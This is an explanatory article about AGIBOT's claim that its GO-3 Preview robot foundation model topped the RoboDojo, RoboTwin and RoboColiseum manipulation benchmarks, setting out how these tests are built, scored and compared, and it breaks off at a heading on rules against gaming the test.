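# AGIBOT GO-3 Preview's first places on RoboDojo, RoboTwin and RoboColiseum

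## Robot foundation models and AGIBOT's claim

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that controls a robot's movements from camera images and an instruction in ordinary language. Its developers train it on data from many tasks so that they can later adapt it to new tasks and new robots. The Shanghai robot maker AGIBOT announced one such model, GO-3 Preview, on 29 October 2026. The company said that it had ranked first on RoboDojo, RoboTwin and RoboColiseum, three public tests of robot manipulation, meaning the handling of objects with arms and grippers. Whether these rankings show that a robot is more capable depends on what the tests measure, how their organisers score them, and how well the results carry over to a shop or a factory.

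AGIBOT, which says it was founded in February 2023, makes both robots and the models that control them. According to the business journalist 申 in *GPT-6 Astra来了，稚晖君为什么说本体越来越重要?*, it shipped 9,700 robots in the first half of 2026, more than 43% of the world market by the research firm Counterpoint's count, and took in nearly 2 billion yuan in the same period. In mid-October it began raising money at a valuation of about 50 billion yuan, which delayed a planned Hong Kong listing until 2027, according to the technology site DoNews in *智元想做具身智能的“安卓”，但安卓的赚钱逻辑不在系统里*.

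### From camera image to arm movement

Engineers use the word *policy* for the program that turns camera images, the robot's state and an instruction into movements. Suppose a two-armed robot stands at a table and a person gives it the instruction "put the cup on the shelf". Cameras on the head and wrists take pictures. Sensors in the arms measure the angle of every joint and the opening of each gripper. The policy takes in all of this together with the instruction and computes the next movement as a list of numbers. For an arm with seven joints and a gripper, that can mean eight numbers for each instant: seven target angles and one gripper opening. In symbols,

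*a* = π(*o*, *s*, *l*),

where *o* stands for the images, *s* for the state of the joints and grippers, *l* for the instruction, π for the policy and *a* for the movement.

The motors carry out the movement, the cameras take new pictures, and the computation runs again. This loop produces all the reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. If the cup slips a little in the gripper, the next picture shows the slip, and a good policy produces a movement that corrects for it. With a poor policy, the robot continues as if the cup were still upright, and small errors accumulate until the cup hits the edge of the shelf.

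A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a robot foundation model that takes images and text as input and outputs actions. It converts pieces of the image and words of the instruction into lists of numbers and processes them together, which lets it connect the word "cup" with the part of the image that shows the cup. A further stage turns the result into joint movements. According to *部署态加速，智元要打通物理AI全链路* (2026), from the technology outlet 36Kr, a robot with the usual design may have the right next step but no estimate of its consequences, so an arm reaching for a cup may knock over whatever is beside it. AGIBOT built GO-3 Preview to predict the outcome of an action before taking it.

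Much of the training data comes from people steering robots through tasks by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. Training then adjusts the network until its output comes close to what the operator did. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (Team AgiBot-World, 2025) describes a dataset of more than a million movement sequences recorded with AGIBOT's G1 robot, covering 217 tasks and over 3,000 objects. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* describes how the team repeatedly gathered a small set of demonstrations, trained a policy on it, ran the policy on a robot, and changed the way it collected data where the policy fell short.

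A policy's output numbers only make sense for a particular robot body, or *embodiment*, with its own arms, grippers, cameras and reach. An arm with six joints can't directly use seven joint angles, and a camera mounted ten centimetres higher shows the same cup in a different place. Moving a model to another body therefore usually takes more training. For example, the *DreamZero β Epoch 3 checkpoint*, a model on the sharing site Hugging Face, started from a version trained on the G1, whose arms have seven joints. Its developers retrained that version on RoboDojo data from a two-armed robot with six joints per arm, for 26,250 steps, or three passes through the data.

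### Why robot models are hard to compare

An *episode* is one attempt at one task from one starting arrangement, such as a particular cup at a particular spot on the table. Testers run many episodes, moving the cup or swapping it for another. The *success rate* is the share of episodes in which the robot completed the whole task. A *task score* also gives credit for completing part of it.

The choice between them can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test divides the cup task into four stages worth 25 points each: grasping the cup, lifting it clear of the table, carrying it to the shelf, and setting it upright and letting go. Two hypothetical policies run ten episodes each.

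| | Complete episodes | Incomplete episodes | Success rate | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 5 | 5, all failing at the grasp | 50% | 50 |
| Policy B | 3 | 7, all failing at the last stage | 30% | 82.5 |

Policy A puts more cups on the shelf than policy B, which gets the cup to the shelf every time but then tips it over in seven episodes out of ten. A shopkeeper would prefer A, but an engineer might well prefer B because it has only one fault left to fix. A score of 60 therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it measures completed tasks or partial progress.

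Ten episodes are also far too few. When success rates are near 50%, a gap of five percentage points between two policies becomes statistically significant at the usual 95% level only after roughly 770 episodes for each. If an episode takes two minutes, including the time a person needs to put the cup back, that is about 26 hours of robot time per policy for a single task. Testing a dozen models on dozens of tasks soon takes months, requires staff to supervise, and wears out the hardware.

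Small numbers of attempts are also a problem in reports of real work. *从“惊艳演示”到“持续作业”* (张, 2026) relays AGIBOT's report that a robot's success rate in a Shanghai convenience store rose from 28.6% on the first day to a steady 85.7% after the fifth. The number of attempts isn't given. The rates match two and six successes out of seven, but they could also come from larger counts, which would make the improvement much firmer evidence.

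Laboratories also use different robots. When one team gets 80% with its arms and cameras and another gets 70% with its own, the difference may come from the model, the gripper, the calibration or the lighting. OpenDriveLab's *Open-sourcing GO-1* (2025), written by the developers of AGIBOT's first robot foundation model, says that engineers instinctively blame the model for poor accuracy, but that one of the team's hardest lessons concerned the whole chain, from hardware setup and data collection through to deployment. A published success rate therefore reflects the laboratory's equipment and procedures as well as the model.

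Simulation avoids much of this. A computer can place a virtual cup at the same spot for every model, reset the scene instantly and run many scenes in parallel. AGIBOT publishes its own simulator, Genie Sim 3.0, and presents it as a scalable benchmark for research institutions and industrial robotics teams. But simulators calculate motion from simplified rules, and the simplifications cause the most trouble with contact, such as how a rubber fingertip deforms around a handle, when a wet glaze starts to slip or how a cable drags at the wrist. A policy can succeed in simulation with a grip that would fail on a real cup. Roboticists call the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on a physical robot the *sim-to-real gap*.

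Organisers of public tests settle these trade-offs differently, so their rankings differ. In early October 2026, the Chinese evaluation group SuperCLUE published a ranking of AI models as robot "brains", based partly on trials with physical robots, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first. 快科技's *具身大脑榜单出炉* (2026), which reported the ranking, cautions that such leaderboards use different test sets and often disagree.

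### The announcement of 29 October 2026

AGIBOT presented GO-3 Preview on 29 October 2026 at its Innovation Day at the Shanghai World Expo Center. The speaker was Yao Maoqing, a co-founder and co-president who heads the company's embodied-AI business. 东方财富网's *智元发布最新具身基座模型GO-3 Preview 将于2026年底开源* (2026) reported the launch at 11:03 that morning. AGIBOT's English press release about the event (2026) has a Shanghai dateline of the same date, though its headline was about Worken, a measure of productive robot work that the company proposed that day.

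AGIBOT's claim, as 张 reports it, is that GO-3 Preview had "topped" the RoboDojo, RoboTwin and RoboColiseum leaderboards. 路 (2026), in *智元GO-3 Preview与Genie Master计划全面开源*, adds that the model had reached the top of all three "this week". The claim therefore covers only the rankings as they stood in the last week of October 2026, and GO-3 Preview may not keep its first places as new models enter.

AGIBOT named these three leaderboards because of their connection to GPT-6. Yao said they had recently been used to assess that model's ability to control robots, according to *具身下半场怎么打*, a report by 齐 (2026) for the technology site Leiphone. GPT-6 Astra is a *general-purpose model*, which handles text and images for many kinds of work and which OpenAI did not build specifically to control robots. GO-3 Preview is a *specialist policy*, which AGIBOT trained on robot data for that one purpose. Astra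 had recently proved able to direct robots through some manipulation tasks, and 申 writes that this raised the question at the Expo Center of what a robot company's own models are worth if a general-purpose model can do the same.

GO-3 Preview's three first places were a direct response to the question because they came on the same tests that had raised it. RoboColiseum's link to general-purpose models is well documented. Its organisers published a trial of GPT, Claude and Gemini models on 20 October, nine days before the event, and 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026) covers that trial. 网易's *刚刚，国产模型拿下三大榜单第一！年底全面开源* (2026) reports that GO-3 Preview finished ahead of GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo. The link for RoboTwin rests on Yao's remark, as 齐 relays it.

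According to Yao, AGIBOT picked the three benchmarks because a famous rival had results on them. That is a sensible way to answer a challenge from that rival, but a weaker reason to treat the benchmarks as a fair sample of everything a robot might have to do. AGIBOT also did not present the contest as one that a single kind of model must win. Yao expects general-purpose models to take over long-range planning and to call on skills trained into VLAs as tools, 申 reports.

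### The promise of an open release

Yao also said that AGIBOT planned to release GO-3 Preview in full as open source by the end of 2026, along with Genie Master, a separate framework that organises long tasks and tracks a robot's progress through them. On 20 November DoNews still described the release as planned, with no sign that the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or code had come out.

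Neither 东方财富网 nor 路 specifies a licence or lists what "in full" includes, and "open" can mean many things. GO-1 offers a precedent. AGIBOT launched that model in March 2025, and its developers announced the open release about six months later, on 19 September. The project's repository, AgiBot World, has a Creative Commons licence that lets people copy and adapt the material for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source and share their adaptations on the same terms. A university laboratory can work within those limits, but they prevent a competing manufacturer from putting the material into a product.

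The weights matter more than the licence for judging the three first places. With the weights, a laboratory could run GO-3 Preview on its own robots, with cups and shelves that AGIBOT did not choose, and count the failures itself.

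## What RoboTwin tests

RoboTwin is a test for two-armed robots that runs entirely in simulation. The robot works at a table, where it stacks bowls, presses a stapler, hangs up a mug or hands a block from one gripper to the other, and a program checks whether it finished the task. The published score is a success rate, so a robot that drops the second bowl gets no credit for the episode.

### Two versions and more than one leaderboard

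Mu, Chen and colleagues presented the first version of RoboTwin in *RoboTwin*, a paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. They wanted to produce training data without people steering robots by remote control. Their software starts from a single photograph of an object, such as a hammer, and builds 3D models of it and of similar objects. Marks on each model show where to grip it and which part acts on other objects. A language model then breaks "hit the block with the hammer" into steps and writes code that lines up the hammer head with the block.

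That version had 14 tasks. *RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raised the number to 50 and added *domain randomization*, which randomly changes the lighting, background, clutter and similar features of a simulated scene. On the project's website, Chen and colleagues trace the work to a 2024 workshop paper.

As 张 reports it, AGIBOT's claim refers only to "RoboTwin", with no version or score. The version is almost certainly 2.0. Ecosyste.ms' *RoboTwin Bimanual Robotic Manipulation Platform*, a directory entry with data from April 2026, reproduces the developers' description, which lists 2.0 as the latest version and links to a leaderboard.

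That leaderboard is the most likely place for AGIBOT's result, but there are other RoboTwin rankings. The *RoboTwin Track Guide* from the robotics company GigaAI describes a separate contest that the company ran in 2026, with its own rules and results table. Other sites collect RoboTwin scores from research papers.

### How the simulator produces demonstrations

RoboTwin 2.0 runs on SAPIEN, a physics engine that computes how objects move and collide. Chen and colleagues supplied 731 objects in 147 categories. The simulator supports five kinds of robot arm (Franka, UR5, Piper, ARX-X5 and Aloha-AgileX), but the benchmark uses only Aloha-AgileX, which has two arms, each with six joints and a gripper. According to *RoboTwin 2.0*, Hugging Face's guide to running the test with its robotics software, a policy receives pictures from a head camera and two wrist cameras and returns 14 numbers at each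 time step, seven per arm. A first place on RoboTwin is therefore a result for one simulated robot, which AGIBOT does not make.

A language model writes a short program to move the virtual arms in the demonstrations, so nobody has to steer them. It works from the task's name, a description, a list of available commands and some examples. The simulator runs the program ten times and logs each failure, such as a missed grasp by the left gripper. A second model, which can interpret images, examines pictures of the runs and tries to find the step that went wrong. The language model then rewrites the program. This repeats until the program succeeds often enough or five rewrites have failed.

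On ten tasks that both versions of RoboTwin support, the feedback loop raised the automatically written programs' average success rate from 62.1% to 71.3%. Across all 50 tasks, however, the average was 43.3%, and the programs never succeeded on 18 of them. The image-reading model was a large part of the difficulty. When Chen and colleagues tested it on 130 recorded attempts, its assessments were correct for only 43%.

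The programs that supply the benchmark's data work better than the automatic ones. With Aloha-AgileX, they succeed in 78.8% of attempts on average. They reach 74% on turning a switch, where the automatic programs scored zero, so people evidently wrote or repaired many of them.

These programs can also look up the exact position of every object in the simulator, while a policy must work it out from the pictures. A policy can still outscore the program it learned from. The program for lifting a pot works in only 27% of attempts with Aloha-AgileX, but a policy called ACT reached 88% on the same task. This is probably because the training data contain only successes. According to RoboTwin's user instructions, the collection software first searches for enough usable starting arrangements, then replays and records them.

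### Stacking bowls on a tidy table and a cluttered one

One RoboTwin task is to stack two bowls. In the Easy setting, the robot does this on a clean table, with the same lighting and tabletop as in the demonstrations.

In the randomized setting, called Hard, five things change. Unrelated objects from the library stand around the bowls. The tabletop and background use textures from a collection of about 11,000 images, which an image generator produced and people filtered. The lights vary in colour, type, brightness and position. The table's height varies by up to three centimetres, enough that a policy that has memorised the usual height can close its gripper above the bowl's rim or push it into the tabletop. Finally, the instruction uses unfamiliar wording. A language model produced 60 phrasings for each task and 15 descriptions of each object, and Chen and colleagues reserved ten of the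 phrasings and three of the descriptions for testing.

When the software adds clutter in RoboTwin's Hard setting, it leaves out any object that looks like a bowl or has a similar meaning, because such an object might confuse the policy. The setting therefore doesn't test whether a robot can pick the two bowls a person asks it to stack when bowls of several sizes are next to each other, as on a real kitchen shelf.

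RoboTwin is difficult in other ways. Chen and colleagues trained ACT from scratch on RoboTwin's demonstrations, and it stacked two bowls in 82% of Easy episodes but in none of the Hard ones. Pi0, a VLA that had already been trained on large amounts of robot data, succeeded in 91% of Easy episodes and 41% of Hard ones. With three bowls, its success rates were 66% and 24%.

Domain randomization is also a training method, which is mainly how RoboTwin's developers promote it. If the tabletop is white in every demonstration, a network may learn to find the bowl by its contrast with white. When the surface changes every time, that contrast is no longer dependable, and the bowl's shape becomes the more reliable cue.

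Chen and colleagues checked this by giving two robot foundation models, Pi0 and RDT, extra training on 9,600 simulated demonstrations from 32 tasks. One copy of each model trained in tidy scenes and another in randomized ones. Both copies then learned new tasks from tidy demonstrations alone and were tested in randomized scenes. Over eight tasks, Pi0's average success rate was 24.9% after the tidy training and 29.1% after the randomized training. RDT's average was 14.6% after the tidy training and 24.8% after the randomized training, and its success rate at stacking two bowls rose from 8% to 49%. The randomized training didn't help on every task, and Pi0 did worse after it on two of the eight.

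A trial on a physical robot produced larger gains, but they are harder to interpret. After training on ten real demonstrations, RDT stacked bowls on an unfamiliar, cluttered table in 12% of attempts. With 1,000 randomized simulated demonstrations added, it succeeded in 56%. Chen and colleagues did not run the same trial with 1,000 tidy simulated demonstrations, so some of the improvement may come from the hundredfold increase in data.

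### The protocol and the freedom it leaves

Developers train a policy on 50 demonstrations from tidy scenes for each of the 50 tasks. They then test it on each task with 100 episodes in the Easy setting and 100 in the Hard setting. The headline score for each setting is the average success rate across all tasks. Developers use the same training for both settings, so the Hard score measures how well a policy performs in scenes that were not in its RoboTwin demonstrations.

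In the 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues trained a separate copy of each policy for every task. A copy trained only to stack bowls can do so without using the instruction. A single model that handles all 50 tasks faces a different test, because it has to use the instruction or the scene to identify the task. Handling many tasks with one model is closer to what people expect from a robot foundation model.

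Hugging Face lists three requirements for the official leaderboard: training on the 50 clean demonstrations per task, evaluation over 100 episodes per task, and separate success rates for Easy and Hard. These requirements don't specify whether an entrant must use one model for all fifty tasks or may use a separate model for each, and they don't limit what a model has learned beforehand. AGIBOT, with its dataset of more than a million real movement sequences, therefore starts from a very different position than a university group that trains a small network from scratch.

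Earlier training is especially hard to distinguish from training for the test in RoboTwin's case. Chen and colleagues have published more than 100,000 simulated demonstrations of the benchmark's own tasks, about forty times the official allowance, although they are spread over five robots. The project also strongly recommends that users generate their own data. The Hard test is much easier for a model that has practised stacking bowls under odd lighting and among stray objects than for one that has only worked at a clean table. Two scores are comparable only if both entrants state exactly what data they used.

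The three requirements also do not call for anyone to rerun an entrant's model. GigaAI's contest was stricter. It prescribed the training set and asked for videos of the episodes. Its organisers also ran their own evaluation and warned that entrants' simulation scores might not be final. Entrants also had to submit their policy code with instructions for reproducing the result, according to GigaAI's *GigaBrain Challenge 2026 · Track 1*.

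Ai2, a research institute that compiles VLA results across simulated benchmarks, warns that evaluation protocols are not fully standardized and that scores may not be directly comparable. Its compilation also warrants some caution because AI does most of the upkeep.

Even the number of tasks can differ. Hugging Face advises users to skip the task of opening a laptop because its success check is broken. The check relies on a value that only the demonstration program sets. Skipping the task leaves 49. If a model succeeds in 90% of episodes on those, an entrant who omits the laptop task reports 90%, while one who counts it as a failure reports 88.2%.

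### Scores and the room that is left

The 2025 paper's averages over all 50 tasks now serve mainly as history, but they show how much depends on the setting.

| Policy | Training before RoboTwin | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP3 | None | 55.2% | 5.0% |
| Pi0 | Large robot datasets | 46.4% | 16.3% |
| RDT | Large robot datasets | 34.5% | 13.7% |
| ACT | None | 29.7% | 1.7% |
| DP | None | 28.0% | 0.6% |

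DP3 came first in the Easy setting and third in the Hard one, so a claim to be first on RoboTwin is incomplete without the setting. DP3 works from 3D measurements of the scene, and Chen and colleagues attribute part of its success to the simulator providing these without error.

Scores have risen since then, though the size of the increase depends on the source. Wizwand's *Average performance across tasks on RoboTwin Hard setting 2.0*, which collects published results, had OptimusVLA in first place in February 2026 with 38%, followed by Pi0.5 with 29%. On the same list, the original Pi0 has 25%, compared with 16.3% in the 2025 paper. An unchanged model should not gain almost nine points, so the two sets of figures probably come from different tasks or different training. The 38% is also a poor guide to the top of the leaderboard in October 2026, especially if the leading entrants trained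 on randomized scenes.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. RoboTwin runs 5,000 episodes per setting, so chance alone can hide only small differences between models. The table shows the smallest difference that is statistically significant at the 95% level when both models score near the value in the first column.

| Score of the leading models | Failures in 5,000 episodes | Smallest significant gap |
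|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,000 | 1.9 points |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 90% | 500 | 1.2 points |
| 95% | 250 | 0.9 points |

A two-point lead at 90% is unlikely to come from luck in the test episodes. It could still come from luck in training, since the same network trained twice on the same data can end up with somewhat different skills. The laptop task alone can shift a score by 1.8 points, more than the smallest significant gap. Near the top of the scale, differences in what entrants trained on and which tasks they counted can easily affect scores more than a real difference between models.

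Results for single tasks are much less certain. With 100 episodes per task and success rates near 50%, a gap of less than about 14 points between two models could easily be chance. If one model stacks bowls in 55% of Hard episodes and another in 48%, the first may not be better at that task, even if its overall average is clearly higher.

According to Liangjiang New Area's *Liangjiang company tops RoboDojo benchmark for embodied AI* (2026), the original RoboTwin team later built RoboDojo, another of the three leaderboards that GO-3 Preview topped. RoboDojo is a broader test than RoboTwin and includes trials on physical robots.

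## What RoboDojo tests

RoboDojo is plainly a harder test than RoboTwin, and a model that does well on RoboTwin may do badly on it. In August 2026, a policy called Fast-WAM led RoboTwin's leaderboard in the Easy setting with a success rate of 77.8%, according to *XPolicyLab* (Chen, Chen, Nian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for connecting robot policies to tests. A month earlier, Fast-WAM's success rate on RoboDojo was 2.0%. Another policy, Pi0.5, had 70.7% on RoboTwin and 6.9% on RoboDojo. Each policy's two scores come from separate copies, because developers train one for each test on that test's own demonstrations.

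RoboDojo, published in July 2026, has 42 tasks in simulation and 18 on physical robots, with a separate leaderboard for each. The simulated robot has two ARX X5 arms and works at a table in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim simulator. A head camera and two wrist cameras supply the images. RoboDojo sends every policy the same colour images (Si, Bi and colleagues, *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, 2026). Policies do not get the error-free 3D measurements that helped DP3 on RoboTwin.

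### Five abilities

The developers sort the simulated tasks into five groups, each named after the ability they want to test.

Twelve tasks test Generalization, the ability to do familiar jobs in unfamiliar scenes. In one, the robot has to stack three bowls. In half of the episodes, the table looks much as it did in the demonstrations, while in the rest, domain randomization changes the scene, including the bowls. Other tasks include folding clothes, hanging mugs on a rack, and arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number.

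In the six Memory tasks, the robot has to use something it saw or did earlier. For example, an object rides past on a conveyor belt and disappears. More objects follow, and the robot must pick up the one that matches the first. The current camera picture doesn't contain the answer, so a policy that uses only that picture can only guess. In another task, a second robot across the table drops objects into a basket one at a time, and the robot being tested has to repeat the order with its own set.

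Long-Horizon has eight tasks with many steps. To tidy a desk, the robot puts the mouse on its pad, pushes the keyboard into a frame, sets a figurine on a stand, places an alarm clock on top of a drawer, opens the drawer and puts three loose items inside. A robot that succeeds at each of these eight steps 90% of the time, independently of the others, would finish the whole task in only 43% of episodes. Another task is a game of tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moves at random. The robot only has to take its turns until the board is full, and isn't told to win.

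The eight Precision tasks allow very little error in position or angle. In one, the robot inserts three tubes into the narrow holes of a rack, one after another. If it misjudges where a hole is, the tube catches on the rim. In others, it puts a coin into a coin bank or screws three screws into nuts of the same colour.

The last eight tasks, called Open, use instructions and goals that the robot has not practised. In one, an arithmetic equation lies on the table with a number or an operator missing, and the robot has to work out which of the tiles completes it and put that tile in the gap. In another, a board shows a picture of an object, and the robot has to take that object off a moving conveyor.

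These groups test overlapping skills. A robot can fail a Memory task by dropping the object, even if it remembered the right one on the conveyor. The developers saw this with EventVLA, a policy that keeps a record of important earlier moments. Many of its failures came from poor handling or from doing the wrong step, even when it still had the information it needed. A low Memory score is therefore weak evidence of poor memory, at least while policies are also bad at picking things up.

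### Why the Open tasks have no demonstrations

The developers supply 100 demonstrations for each of the 34 tasks in the other four groups. They produced some with software that strings together ready-made movements such as grasping, handing over and inserting. For tasks too hard to automate, people steered the virtual arms with virtual-reality controllers. One extra set of 100 brings the total to 3,500 demonstrations, or about 20.7 hours of movement.

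The developers deliberately left the Open tasks out of the training data. If a policy trained on 100 demonstrations of the equation task, it could learn to imitate the people who solved it, and its result would be a poor measure of how it handles a new request. Without demonstrations, the policy has to combine skills it learned from other tasks. The training data includes robots picking up number tiles and laying them in a row for the largest-number task, but it includes no equations. In the simplest Open task, the robot must lift a named object by ten centimetres. Grasping occurs throughout the training data, but no training task has that goal.

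In the extra set of 100 demonstrations, the robot picks out letters and arranges them to spell "RoboDojo" on cluttered tables, with changing backgrounds and lighting. The demonstrations for the Generalization tasks themselves all come from tidy, standard scenes. A policy therefore trains on cluttered tables, but it gets no demonstrations of stacking bowls on them before the test.

### How the organisers score the simulated tasks

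Each policy attempts every task 50 times, for 2,100 episodes in all. In the Generalization tasks, 25 episodes use the standard scene and 25 use the randomized one. The organisers report a success rate and a task score. Each task has its own table of points for partial progress. In *HexaShell*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave their robot-control system this table along with the instruction.

Every task also has a time limit based on its demonstrations. The developers take the time within which 90% of the demonstrations finished and multiply it by 1.2. If nine out of ten demonstrations of a task took no more than 20 seconds, a policy would have 24 seconds. For short tasks with automatically produced demonstrations, the multiplier is 1.5. A robot usually has time to recover from one fumbled grasp, but not to keep retrying until it succeeds.

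The limit applies to steps of simulated movement and excludes computing time. Gao and colleagues paused the simulation while their model computed, which did not lower its score. With a physical robot, the bowl or the conveyor would have kept moving during the pause.

To get the overall figure, the organisers first average the tasks within each ability and then average the five abilities:

overall = (*G* + *M* + *L* + *P* + *O*) / 5,

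where each letter stands for the average over one group of tasks. They do this so that an ability with many tasks doesn't dominate the total. As a result, single tasks carry different weights.

| Ability | Tasks | Weight of one task | Overall gain from raising one task from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 12 | 1/60 | 1.7 points |
| Long-Horizon | 8 | 1/40 | 2.5 points |
| Precision | 8 | 1/40 | 2.5 points |
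| Open | 8 | 1/40 | 2.5 points |
| Memory | 6 | 1/30 | 3.3 points |

One Memory task counts as much as two Generalization tasks. A company can therefore improve its leaderboard position more by teaching its model the conveyor task than by teaching it to fold clothes, even if its customers care more about folding clothes.

Outside teams also run smaller tests of their own and average the results in the same way. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) counts the standard and randomized versions of the Generalization tasks separately, which gives 54 settings. It runs ten episodes of each, for a total of 540, about a quarter of the official number. The untrained base model succeeded in only one episode, and the length of RoboDojo's tasks explained a large part of the failures. A published RoboDojo score may therefore come from the official evaluation or from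 a shorter run by the model's own developers.

### Eighteen tasks on physical robots

The physical half uses three types of two-armed robot: ARX X5, Piper and Piper X. Each has six tasks of its own. For instance, the ARX X5 puts bread into a toaster and loads objects into a safe, the Piper stacks bowls and plugs in a charger, and the Piper X takes apart a LEGO structure and caps a pen. A policy gets ten trials at each task, or 180 in total.

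Much of the work went into making every trial start the same way. The robot stands at a white table inside a frame with three fixed LED lights and black curtains that keep out daylight. Rigid mounts hold the arms and the head camera in place. Before a trial, a screen shows the live camera picture with a transparent photograph of the planned starting layout on top. A person moves the objects until the two pictures line up. Five testers took 14 seconds on average to restore a scene with five objects.

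The policy can run on a remote computer and send movement commands to the robot over the network. Each trial ends at a time limit of 1.5 times the 90th-percentile demonstration length. The person in charge can also stop a robot that is about to hit the table, the frame or itself.

Three people then score each video independently, without knowing which policy controlled the robot. They give credit for completed sub-steps as well as for the finished task. The organisers filter out cases of strong disagreement, average the remaining marks, and publish the videos and the marks. Entrants can appeal.

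With Pi0.5, all 180 trials took 202 minutes, or a little over a minute each, including the time to reset the scene. The organisers ran the whole physical test three times for each of three policies. The standard deviation of the overall success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points. Success rates on single tasks varied much more. For Pi0.5, the standard deviation was 23.1 points on putting objects into the safe.

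Several physical tasks share a name with a simulated one, but the content can differ. For example, sorting objects involves three categories and three baskets in simulation, but two of each on the Piper X. The Piper and the Piper X don't appear in the simulated half. The developers say they did not build matched pairs of tasks and that the physical half does not measure direct transfer from simulation.

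RoboDojo also uses different networks, trained on different data, for its simulated and physical tests. For the physical tests, the organisers trained a fresh copy of each policy for each robot, using 100 real demonstrations per task. Four operators recorded the demonstrations by moving one pair of robot arms by hand while a second pair of the same type copied them. A good simulation score therefore shows that a policy's design and earlier training work well with RoboDojo's simulated data.

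### The results of July 2026

RoboDojo's organisers trained and tested 30 policies for the first simulation leaderboard, which they froze on 3 July 2026. For most policies, they trained three copies from different random starting points and ran 50 episodes per task with each. They also asked three experienced operators to do the same tasks with virtual-reality controllers under the same time limits. The table shows success rates by ability for the four leading policies, AGIBOT's earlier model GO-1 and the operators. The last column is the overall task score, which determined the ranking.

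| | Generalization | Precision | Long-Horizon | Memory | Open | Overall success rate | Overall task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 8.4% | 8.0% | 14.9% | 12.1% | 0.6% | 8.8% | 13.1 |
| Spatial Forcing | 9.3% | 10.6% | 14.6% | 4.1% | 1.6% | 8.0% | 12.4 |
| Pi0.5 | 8.2% | 5.5% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 1.7% | 6.9% | 11.4 |
| X-VLA | 6.8% | 12.0% | 9.8% | 3.6% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 10.1 |
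| GO-1 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| Human operators | 87.8% | 64.0% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 79.8% | 76.0% | 80.4 |

The best policy completed fewer than one task in eleven. Thirteen of the 30 policies, including GO-1 in 21st place, had overall success rates below 1%. No policy reached 15% on any of the five abilities.

The operators' 76% is a useful reference point, but a policy could exceed it. Each operator had more than 1,000 hours of practice steering simulated robots and had helped produce the training data, yet they failed more than a third of the Precision episodes. Pushing a tube into a rack is easy by hand but harder through a controller and a pair of virtual grippers, without feeling the contact. A policy that scores 80% on RoboDojo would beat people working under that handicap, which is much easier than beating people who do the tasks by hand.

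The weighting also mattered in the contest for first place. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, a model from the Chinese technology company Tencent, led Spatial Forcing by 13.07 to 12.38 in task score. Spatial Forcing, a version of Pi0.5 with additional training in spatial structure, scored higher on Generalization, Precision and Open tasks, but Hy-Embodied led overall mostly because of its Memory score. If all 42 tasks counted equally, the two models would be practically tied, at 12.93 and 12.88.

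One plausible reason for Hy-Embodied's strength in Memory is the way the organisers set up the model. They gave it six earlier images, sampled every 20 steps, which reach back four to five seconds at RoboDojo's recording rate of 25 frames per second. This doesn't cover a typical Memory task, whose demonstrations last 22 seconds on average, but it gives Hy-Embodied more information than a policy that sees only the present. The developers point to its extensive earlier training on robot data.

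The organisers also trained some policies for longer than others. Hy-Embodied trained for 200,000 steps of 128 samples, or 25.6 million samples. Spatial Forcing and Pi0.5 trained on 15.4 million, and GO-1 on 7.4 million. The ranking therefore compares the policies as the organisers trained them, and GO-1 might have done better with a longer run.

Scores fell most sharply in unfamiliar scenes. On the Generalization tasks, Hy-Embodied had a task score of 22.0 in the standard scenes and 1.6 in the randomized ones. Pi0.5 fell from 20.9 to 5.8, Spatial Forcing from 21.3 to 7.0, and GO-1 from 3.2 to 0.01. The extra demonstrations with letters on messy tables evidently did not teach these policies to ignore the mess on other tasks.

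Task scores were well above success rates on the Long-Horizon tasks, where Hy-Embodied had a score of 25.7 and completed 14.9% of episodes. Robots often completed the early steps but failed at a later one. The developers saw one reason for this in a Precision task, where the robot has to pass a thick card from one hand to the other to turn it the right way round before inserting it into a slot. Many policies fumbled the handover and then carried on with the insertion anyway.

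On the Open tasks, the best policy's success rate was 1.7%. The operators reached 79.8% with the same arms and time limits, so the tasks were feasible. The policies could often grasp objects in tasks they had practised, but they almost never used that skill to carry out an unfamiliar request.

The first physical leaderboard covered ten of the 30 policies. Pi0.5 came first, succeeding in 23 of 180 trials (12.8%), with a task score of 22.9. Human operators succeeded every time using the same kind of leader and follower arms that had produced the demonstrations.

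| | ARX X5 | Piper | Piper X | All three robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5 | 13.3% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 12.8% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 3.3% | 18.3% | 0% | 7.2% |
| G0 | 0% | 13.3% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 8.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 3.9% |
| X-VLA | 1.7% | 8.3% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Human operators | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The other five policies had success rates between 0% and 1.7%. Two easy tasks on the Piper, stacking bowls and standing a bottle upright, account for 11 of Pi0.5's 23 successes and 11 of InternVLA-A1's 13. On the Piper X, the ten policies succeeded in two of 600 attempts, both times with Pi0.5. Because each robot has its own tasks, we can't tell from these figures whether the robot or its tasks were difficult. InternVLA-A1 ranked second in these tests but 17th in simulation.

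Later entries soon overtook the simulation results. By 4 August, a model called G0.5 had reached a success rate of 14.9%, according to *XPolicyLab*, while the physical leaderboard still had the same ten policies with the same figures. In October, Si and colleagues compared their system with a leaderboard whose top entry was at about 32%. The table that Gao and colleagues reproduce shows three entries above 50% by the end of that month, one of them from AGIBOT.

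### Rules against gaming the test

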